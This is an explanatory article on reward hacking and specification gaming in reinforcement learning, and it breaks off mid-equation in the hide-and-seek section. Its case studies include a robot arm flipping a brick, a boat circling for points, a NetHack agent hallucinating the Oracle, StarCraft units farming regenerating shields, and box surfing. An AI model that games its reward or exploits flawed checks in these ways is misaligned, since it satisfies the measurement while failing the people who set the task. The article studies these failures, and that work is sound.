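# Reward hacking by reinforcement learners in games, simulators and physical robots

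## What does a reinforcement learner optimise, and what counts as reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that later actions score higher. Engineers have used this method to train robot controllers and game-playing programs, and some of the game-playing programs now beat the best human players. A common fault of the method is reward hacking, in which the program learns behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, a robot arm that should stack one block on another turns a block upside down instead, because the scoring rule gives a high score for that.

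The learner, which most papers call an agent, is the system being trained. At each step it receives an observation, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels of a game screen, and responds with an action. It chooses the action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The surroundings change in response, and a reward function turns what happened into a number, the reward. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a rollout is a record of an episode. Training repeats this loop thousands or millions of times and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Early in training, most actions are close to random. Trying actions whose results are not yet known is called exploration.

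Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an attempt lasts three steps and earns 0.125, then 0.25, then 1.00. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.81 = 1.16. An attempt that earns 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25 has a return of about 0.55. Chance affects both the actions and their results, so training increases the expected return, which is the average return over many attempts.

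The designers' purpose affects what the learner optimises only so far as the reward function expresses it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log the real results of a task separately from the training reward, because the policy optimises the reward as implemented and not the intent behind it.

### The arm that turned the brick over

The rewards in that example come from an experiment run entirely in simulation. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The learner observed the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and orientation of both bricks, and each action set the speeds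 of the joints.

When the team rewarded only a finished stack, the arm did not learn the task, because random movement almost never produces one. The team then added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress: 0.125 for bringing the fingertips to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with 1.00 for the completed stack. The reward function inferred a grasp from the brick's height. It counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. While the team was still designing these rewards, one version measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

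The story is better known from a later DeepMind article, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). It describes a task in which a red block should end up on a blue one, with a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. According to a clarifying comment under the article's copy on the forum LessWrong, the reward was a fixed amount once the bottom face was above 3 cm, although the article could easily be read as saying that more height brought more reward. The flip therefore earned the reward for grasping but never the one for stacking.

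To see why the trick worked, suppose the bricks are cubes 4 cm on a side. The underside of the red cube starts at a height of 0 cm. Stacking the cube on the blue one raises that face to 4 cm, but so does turning it over on the table, so the height of that face doesn't distinguish stacking from flipping. The cube's centre is at 2 cm when the cube is on the table, whichever way up it lies, and at 6 cm when it is on the stack. Requiring the centre to be above 3 cm would therefore have ruled out the flip.

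Even under the faulty rule, stacking would probably have given the arm a much higher return than flipping. In the published results, policies that stacked reliably had average returns above 100 per attempt, whereas 150 steps at 0.25 come to only 37.5. If the faulty version used the same amounts, the arm missed the higher return because flipping was much easier to discover.

### Intended outcome, proxy reward and measurement

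The intended outcome, the proxy reward and the measurement are easy to confuse in this example. The intended outcome is what the designers want, which here is one brick sitting firmly on another. The proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for that outcome because the outcome is too rare, too costly or too vague to score directly. The measurement is the reading used to calculate the reward. In the simulation it was the height of a point on the brick; elsewhere it may be a camera image, a contact sensor reading, the output of a trained classifier or a person's judgement.

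Any one of these can fail while the others work. The simulator supplied the brick's position directly, so the reading was accurate, but the point it measured had little to do with grasping. Popov and colleagues note that with a physical robot, locating the bricks might require extra instruments. If an instrument gave a false reading, even a sound reward rule could give reward in error.

Correcting the reference point does not ensure that an arm that learns to grasp will learn to stack either. The same team saw the arm learn grasps that were no use for stacking. In another case, the arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would include two more conditions, both obvious in hindsight: the top face of the red block must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face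 must line up with the top of the blue block.

### The name, and Goodhart's law

Later papers, including *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), trace the term "reward hacking" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper used it for cases where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. "Specification gaming" is a near-synonym, though some authors distinguish the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment. Under a formal definition restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy reward is higher for one and the true reward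 is higher for the other.

Amodei and colleagues connect the idea with Goodhart's law, a principle from economics which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They imagine a robot that cleans offices. Under ordinary conditions, more cleaning uses more bleach, so a designer might reward the robot for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. The correlation holds only among the behaviours that people have seen, and optimisation can produce a new one. The brick example fits this pattern, because a high underside does go with a grasp among arms that pick things up.

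Amodei's group list Goodhart's law as one of several sources of reward hacking, alongside goals that the learner can only partly observe and the complexity of large systems. They argue that the same few causes recur across very different systems and are therefore worth studying in general, in reply to the objection that such cases have little in common and merely show individual designers choosing badly. The brick example alone cannot show that the problem is general, since a better reference point would have removed that exploit. Showing this requires evidence of how often new exploits appear after repairs, and in how many settings.

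### Four kinds of gap

High reward and the intended outcome can come apart in four places.

The reward itself may be flawed, so that it reinforces the wrong behaviour even when everything else works as designed. Examples include the flipped brick and a well-known simulated boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race.

The flaw may also lie in the environment, where the reward rule is reasonable but the surroundings allow something the designers thought impossible. For example, a bug in the physics simulator might throw a brick into the air when the fingers squeeze one corner, so that the brick gains height without being grasped. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to real machines, even though those have no simulator bugs. In their view, the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the domain works, and real systems can rest on false assumptions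 too. A program that optimises road traffic, for instance, may depend on the assumption that the routing infrastructure has no software faults.

In a third group of cases, the learner's actions corrupt the measurement, changing the reading but not the thing being measured. *Parenting* (2019) contains a toy version on a simulated grid, where a learner should water dry yellow plants, which then turn green. If it steps into a bucket of water, the whole garden looks green, so a reward that counts green squares makes the bucket more attractive than watering. The office robot described by Amodei and colleagues can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The most extreme case is what they call wireheading, in which a learner tampers with the sensor or computer that produces its reward. In principle, any learner that can act on the hardware could do this, because every reward function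 runs on a physical device.

Finally, the reward may leave out part of the surroundings. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way if going round it takes longer. The robot still delivers the box, and the fallen vase is a side effect, a change that brings neither reward nor penalty. Amodei's group treat side effects as a separate problem from reward hacking, but both arise when the objective omits something the designer cares about.

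These categories overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, uses only the first two, flawed rewards and flawed environments. It calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's constraints specify the task together. The brick example fits under either reward or measurement, depending on whether one blames the rule or the sensor point it relied on. Sorting failures this way gives a first guess at how to fix them. A flawed reward needs a new rule, and a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint.

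### Failure to learn, and learning the wrong goal

A learner can do badly without hacking its reward. When Popov's team rewarded an arm only for stacking, it earned almost no reward and stacked nothing, so it had failed to learn. In reward hacking, the reward is high, or at least rising, but the learner does not achieve the intended outcome.

Goal misgeneralisation, in which the learner acquires the wrong goal even though the reward function is correct, is harder to tell apart from hacking. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a learner on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward, 10 points, comes from reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the learner generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go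 right, which in training always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and could copy a partner who knew it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the learner kept following, although it lost reward at each wrong sphere and its observations included those losses. Because it still steered skilfully round obstacles, it kept reaching wrong spheres and did worse than if it had stood still. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it lost this ability and got stuck in one place.

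These cases differ from hacking in the reward the learner receives. A learner that hacks its reward scores well while it misbehaves, whereas the coin-runner and the sphere-follower score badly as soon as conditions change. The labels are less firm than this test, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, which would make a coin that never moves a specification error too.

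### Hack or creative solution

The learning process does not distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions. Amodei and colleagues observe that what the designer regards as a bug is just how the environment works for the learner. The same search also produces solutions that people admire. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line, although convention allowed that kind of move only on the third or fourth. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move, known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game.

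Both the move and the flip were surprising, and both were effective by the standard used in training. They differ in whether they achieved what the designers wanted. The rules of Go define a win completely, so a program that earns its reward by winning has also achieved the intended outcome. The reward rule for the brick omitted part of what the designers wanted, so the arm could satisfy it without doing the intended task. The same flip would have been a good solution if the task had been to turn bricks over.

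Whether an exploit counts as reward hacking also depends on the purpose of the research. Someone comparing learning algorithms on a video game may want to know only which scores highest, in which case an exploit is a success. Krakovna and colleagues therefore place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and state that they know of no objective way to divide it. Judging a solution requires knowing what the designers intended, but they can seldom state this completely because they make many assumptions without noticing. For example, Popov's team presumably hadn't thought to require that the brick stay the right way up until they saw the arm turn it over.

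## Why does exploration find strategies that people would not use?

Popov's arm must have first tipped a brick over by accident, during its early random movements. The reward made that movement more likely to recur. Later attempts varied the movement, and the variations that scored better became more likely in turn, so the arm gradually learned to tip the brick over reliably.

A policy that starts from random weights has no knowledge of human custom or common sense, and the algorithm compares behaviours only by the returns they earn. A person asked to stack two bricks has handled objects and followed requests for years, and so unconsciously rules out turning one over instead. How soon the learner tries a strategy depends on how easily random actions produce it, not on how odd it would look to a person.

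### Reward and ease of discovery

Imagine a task with two ways to earn reward. The intended solution is worth 10 per episode, but random behaviour finds it only once in a million episodes. An exploit is worth 4 and turns up once in a hundred. Early in training, the average push that a typical algorithm gives to a strategy is roughly its reward multiplied by the chance of finding it:

$$\text{intended: } 10 \times 0.000001 = 0.00001 \qquad \text{exploit: } 4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$$

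In the first 10,000 episodes, the learner finds the exploit about 100 times and has about a 1% chance of finding the intended solution even once. On average, training therefore pushes the learner 4,000 times more strongly towards the exploit than towards the intended solution, although the exploit earns less than half as much reward.

After that the imbalance grows. Suppose training continues until 99 episodes in 100 use the exploit and only the remaining one resembles the original random behaviour. The learner would then find the intended solution once in 100 million episodes. That success would earn a reward of 10 instead of the usual 4, but it would shift the policy only slightly, and the next might take almost as many episodes to find. With unlimited training and exploration that never stopped, the learner should eventually adopt the better strategy, but real training runs end long before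 that.

The designers could balance the two pushes at the start by raising the reward for the intended solution from 10 to 40,000. They could also keep the reward at 10 and make the solution easy enough to find that random behaviour reached it once in 250 episodes. Shaping rewards make solutions easier to find, but the agent can exploit each of them too, as happened with the grasping reward for Popov's arm.

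The chance of completing a real task through random actions can be lower than one in a million. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers tried to train learners to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, using the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do it. A learner that started from random actions earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, an easy but inefficient method that requires no logs.

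### Admired discoveries, and a humanoid that slid

Variation and reinforcement also produced AlphaGo's Move 37. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver attributes such moves to millions of small discoveries that accumulate as the program plays against itself. He saw the same process in a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which over 40 days of training rediscovered the joseki, corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and then replaced some of them with its own. Players now study the new sequences. Marc Lanctot, who also worked on AlphaGo, cites a 2023 finding by Shin and colleagues that creative moves by programs like these have improved human play.

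Conventions save people from considering every option, but they can also keep people from noticing good ones. The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes made bets many times the size of the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says top players had neglected such bets because they associated them with bad players.

People also avoid some strategies because they are risky. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, played Germany as a naval power and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on a related program, suspects that this opening would improve his average results. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Reinforcement learning increases the expected return, so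 training doesn't discourage a risky strategy that does better on average unless the reward penalises risk.

The same kind of search can find behaviour that nobody asked for. In a common simulated benchmark, a humanoid robot must walk forward as fast as it can, and the simulator ends the attempt once the torso drops below a set height. This limit saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might take good steps for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, and the penalties for thrashing would count against the good steps.

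Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the limit to see what would happen. Their algorithm combined reinforcement learning with a search for varied gaits, and it looked for gaits covering every possible proportion of time each foot could spend on the ground. The team had assumed a proportion of zero was impossible. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

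The slide would be a failure for someone who wanted a walking robot, but Batra's team was looking for unusual gaits, so for them it was a legitimate find. The reward for moving forward had never required the robot to stay upright. That requirement had come from the height limit, although engineers commonly describe the limit as a way to speed up training.

### Rewards for novelty, and the noisy TV

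When the task reward is rare, designers often pay the learner to explore. They add a bonus whenever it reaches something unfamiliar:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t + \beta\, b(s_t), \qquad b(s) = \lVert f_\theta(s) - \hat{f}(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $s_t$ is what the learner observes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus $b$, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). The network $\hat{f}$ has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers that serves as an arbitrary code. The network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the codes of observations the learner has already met. *HAC Explore* (2021) explains that the error of $f_\theta$ works as a measure of novelty because it should be lower the more often the learner has visited a state.

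Suppose the fixed network gives a room the code (0.2, 0.9). On the first visit the trained network predicts (0.7, 0.1), so the bonus is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. After many visits it predicts (0.25, 0.88), and the bonus is only about 0.003. The learner now gets more reward by going somewhere else.

With this bonus, Burda's team beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to learn, without showing the learner any human play. The bonus is only a rough measure, though. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it is a distance in an arbitrary space rather than a count of visits, and that how fast it fades depends on the details of how the network learns.

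A novelty bonus is a proxy for useful exploration, and it fails when the learner can always find something new to see. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes a thought experiment known as the noisy TV problem, in which the learner comes across a screen that shows unique images forever. Each image triggers the bonus again, so the learner can earn more by watching the screen than by exploring.

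Some other bonuses reward the learner for failing to predict what it will observe next, so randomness alone is enough to earn them. If the learner watches a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, even after a million tosses. The bonus therefore rewards watching something nobody could predict as well as something the learner hasn't yet learned.

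*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* proposes a bonus for errors in the learner's predictions of its own return. A screen that has no effect on the return causes no such errors, but a slot machine might still trap the learner because its randomness does affect the return.

Peter Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that he ran into a real version of the noisy TV while training a learner on the video game Pokémon Red. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the learner had seen. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was similar enough, it rewarded the learner and stored the new screen. This worked well at first, and the learner soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated water, flowers and characters walking about.

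Each animation repeats, but together they can keep producing new screens for a long time. If the water and the flowers each had 8 frames and a character could stand in 20 places, a single view could produce 8 × 8 × 20 = 1,280 different screens. Whidden raised how much a screen had to differ to count as new. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the learner explored the rest of the map.

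Dharna and colleagues note that the trap required a reward for novelty, random animation, and a learner that observed raw pixels. A learner that observed only that flowers were present would have avoided it, although it might have found another endless source of novelty in what it could observe.

### Starting from human play

If blind variation leads to strange strategies, starting from human behaviour ought to help. The Minecraft team tested this. They recorded hired players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network on the recordings to infer players' actions from video. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the players. They then trained the policy further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, such as 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for the diamond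 pickaxe itself.

To keep the learner close to human play, the team penalised it for drifting away from the imitating policy:

$$L = \rho \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_\theta)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they give to actions. If the weight $\rho$ was too large, the learner could not properly optimise the reward, and if it was too small, the learner forgot skills before they had earned any reward. The team therefore started with a weight of 0.2 and reduced it slightly after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, ending near 0.03. Without a reward to guide it, the learner tried what a player might do next, whereas an ordinary learner would have acted at random.

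The pretrained learner averaged a reward of about 13. A version with extra imitation training on videos of the early game averaged 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Hired players given the same goal made one in 12% of episodes. Without the penalty, the early-game version obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

Learning from human video did not prevent an exploit, however. According to Dharna and colleagues, a player who clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear without having crafted it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The learner that started from the general video model collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but then had no working table on which to make a wooden pickaxe.

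The early-game version did not do this. The researchers hypothesize that it was more likely to craft real items from the start because its training videos consistently showed people crafting basic items properly. Real tools allowed it to mine, and three blocks of iron ore alone earned a reward of 4. Once the learner was regularly reaching such rewards, the exploit was still available, but an episode spent on fake items would have scored worse than an ordinary one.

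The two accounts of the general model differ on how far it got. Dharna and colleagues report that it failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe, and that the researchers attributed this mainly to the glitch. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the model learns to mine iron ore and make furnaces but not to smelt iron, probably because the pretrained policy was so unlikely to try smelting. The accounts may describe different runs. In both, the early-game version did better, but the glitch may not be the main reason.

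### The hallucinated Oracle

Human knowledge can also enter through the reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained a learner to play NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." They showed a large language model, Llama 2, many pairs of messages and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They then trained a network on the answers to score messages, and used the scores as an extra reward. This reward shrank each time a message recurred within an episode, which discouraged the learner from triggering the same message repeatedly.

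One of their tasks was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Reaching her normally requires fighting well and surviving for a long time, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. When trained on the task reward and the message reward together, the learner succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to the paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, even though it almost never left the first level.

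Instead, the learner survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse. The corpse contains a hallucinogen, which makes other monsters look like creatures from elsewhere in the game. The learner then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software recorded a success because it checked only whether the neighbouring character looked like the Oracle.

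A learner trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the message reward, which on its own produced fairly human-like play, gave the learner new abilities it could use to exploit the flawed success check. They call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can produce an exploit when combined.

The team also reworded the language model's instructions while keeping the meaning very similar, and the learner then went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. In another test, success counted only if the character was not hallucinating. The original method had a lower success rate under this rule but still did well. The language model's knowledge could therefore support either strategy, and a small change in wording was enough to change which one the learner used.

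### Do more capable learners hack more?

The Oracle case suggests that skill can make an exploit possible. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea more systematically. They designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained learners on them, and scored the results with a separate "true" reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

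| Simulated task | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic test, the learner controlled a car that had to join a highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the flawed reward favoured a high average speed across all cars. Learners with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed went up, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car made no progress. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition, and warn that it is hard to predict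 from trends among smaller networks.

The team tried three other measures of capability, each in a single task. With longer training in Riverraid, the true reward rose for a time and then fell. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. More testing for the virus, which gave the learner better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, so they were not obviously bad.

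In one Riverraid test, the flawed reward function rewarded the learner for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Greater capability generally raised the score, because larger networks steered better and survived longer, and so passed more of the checkpoints that give points. But some learners also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

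The team built these rewards to be flawed, so five failures in nine does not estimate how often rewards fail in general. Some of the failures also depend on whose goals count. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but this counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost to a patient who could not easily afford more insulin. A larger network may also be able to carry out a more precise strategy once it has found one, without exploring more widely.

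*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan's results as a reason to expect that rewards will become harder to specify correctly as policies improve. If so, limiting the learner's power to optimise might help, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews several proposals for doing this. Dharna and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that models trained on human knowledge can "supercharge" reward hacking. Their examples show that this is possible, but because they set out to collect surprising behaviour, the examples can't show whether hacking becomes more or less frequent as learners improve.

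The early-game Minecraft learner and the reworded NetHack instructions support a more hopeful reading, in which good prior knowledge steers the search towards the intended solution. Both readings can be true, because knowledge and skill can change the chance of finding any strategy, whether wanted or not. Suppose that, in the invented task, imitating people raised the chance of finding the intended solution from one in a million to one in a hundred. The intended solution's push would then be 0.1 against the exploit's 0.04, and training would favour the intended solution. But if imitation also made the learner skilled enough to find the exploit in one episode in ten, the exploit's push would rise to 0.4 and training would favour the exploit again.

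## What have learners exploited in games and simulators?

Many of the best-documented exploits come from games and simulators, because the software keeps the score and researchers can replay the behaviour as often as they like. Some came from methods other than reinforcement learning. The policies for the games Q\*bert and Doom came from evolutionary search, which changes a policy's parameters at random and favours the changes that score well. In NetHack, people wrote the most successful programs by hand.

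### Points that never run out

CoastRunners is a computer game in which the player steers a boat round a course against other boats. Most people assume the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learner that the company trained using those points as the reward. The learner found a lagoon where three targets reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

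Circling pays because the reward never runs out. If a loop earns $c$ points every $k$ steps, its return, counted from the first payment, is

$$c + \gamma^k c + \gamma^{2k} c + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

Suppose the lagoon gives 30 points every 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The loop is then worth about 76 points after discounting. A designer could add a bonus for finishing, but if the finish line were 200 steps away, the bonus would have to be about 570 points to match the loop.

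OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Judged by score alone, this learner would have seemed an excellent racer, and only its behaviour on the screen showed otherwise. OpenAI did not report a fix, but suggested that learners could imitate people, receive human ratings of their attempts, or learn from similar games that finishing matters. It also warned that experience of other games could mislead a learner. One that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

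DeepMind's (2020) article on specification gaming treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. The boat had found the strategy with the highest return, so longer training would not have helped, whereas the arm that flipped a brick had probably missed a higher return. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same scoring rule might have caused no trouble if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon.

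Another endless loop turned up in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with a simple evolution strategy. In each round they made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, played a game with each, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. One of the resulting policies gathered some points and then, instead of trying to finish the level, waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The policy lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat this. The researchers found the behaviour by watching the policy play, and reported it as an interesting solution rather than a fault.

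In the strategy game StarCraft II, reinforcement learners earned extra reward by leaving enemies alive and damaging them repeatedly. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, introduced a set of small battles in which a separate learner controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. The learners earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the learners would pass up chances to kill these units, let the shields recover, and then damage them again.

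*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives the benchmark's rewards as the amount of damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Killing the last enemy therefore earns 210 in bonuses. If that enemy has 50 points of shield, letting the shield regrow and shooting it down again five times earns 250, and the team may still be able to win afterwards. Subtracting one point of reward for each point of shield regrown would cancel the gain from each cycle. Dharna and colleagues mention that a patch stopped the exploit, but they don't say what it changed.

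### NetHack: who was exploiting the score?

To win NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Wins are so rare that researchers commonly reward the game's own score instead. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for training on the game, defends the score as a sensible proxy because it rises with depth, enemies killed, gold and knowledge of magical items. But it also notes that expert players can win while keeping their score low. Recorded winning scores vary roughly a hundredfold, from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions.

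A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, showed the weakness of this proxy. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of descending. The organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), attributes the choice to the teams, many of which used strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress.

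The second description fits the leading entries better, because people wrote them all by hand. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes the strategy of the winner, AutoAscend, which stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down quickly. Building up strength before a dangerous descent is partly prudent play. Programs trained by deep reinforcement learning had a median score about a third of that of the hand-written ones. The competition is therefore good evidence that the score was a poor target, but weaker evidence about what learners discover for themselves. The organisers suggested that future contests could credit specific achievements on the way to winning.

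### Flaws in the software around the game

Jakob Foerster, another member of the StarCraft team, told Dharna and colleagues about an exploit unrelated to how the team counted damage. In early experiments without shaping rewards, the reward went up during training, and the researchers thought the learners were getting better at fighting. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the units had run outside the area where the learners could control them. There, StarCraft II's built-in AI took over, fought fairly well and won the reward for the learners.

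This exploit was easy to learn because running in one direction takes far less skill than coordinating several units in a battle. The reward wasn't obviously at fault, since the designers wanted the team to win and it did. But they had assumed, without saying so, that the learners would do the fighting. Samvelyan's team changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues say this episode came after the shield exploit was fixed, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, so it is unclear whether fixing one exploit led to the next.

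One of Chrabaszcz's policies scored nearly a million points within the time limit through a bug in Q\*bert itself. It finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random pattern. The game should have moved on to the second level, but instead the platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly. The researchers say they do not know why.

The policy could not trigger the bug reliably. The team tested the same network in 30 games, starting each with up to 30 random actions to vary the conditions. A few games scored close to a million points, but 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so it was not close to a typical score. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Someone who saw only the three averages might have concluded that the first run had produced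 a much better player.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not remove the bug. They were comparing training methods on standard games, and they list the discovery among their method's strengths, although it showed little about skill at the game as people play it.

### Flaws in physics engines

A physics engine is a program that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. It can be accurate for ordinary motion and still allow something physically impossible in an unusual situation. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports several such situations in a game of hide-and-seek simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use.

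Two teams of reinforcement learners, hiders and seekers, played against each other in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. Learners could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points directly for doing so.

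In early versions the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. A list of exploits reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub instead describes hiders running off with a box, and only in rare cases. In both accounts, the designers had assumed a confined space without enforcing one, and the physics worked correctly. The designers added walls and a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If this applied at every step, a hider who ran away and stayed hidden would get 1 − 10 = −9 per step, much worse than staying inside and being seen.

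With that exploit gone, each team developed new strategies in response to the other's. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the shelter walls. Ten million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers thought this would be the final stage.

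After about 380 million games, the seekers found a way round the defence. They brought a box to one of the locked ramps, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box across the floor to the shelter. The team called this box surfing. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had not expected it.

The flaw was in how the learners moved. A learner's movement action applied a force directly to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground, and grabbing an object fixed the object to the body. If a learner of mass $m$ holds a box of mass $M$ and applies a force $F$, then, ignoring friction, both accelerate at

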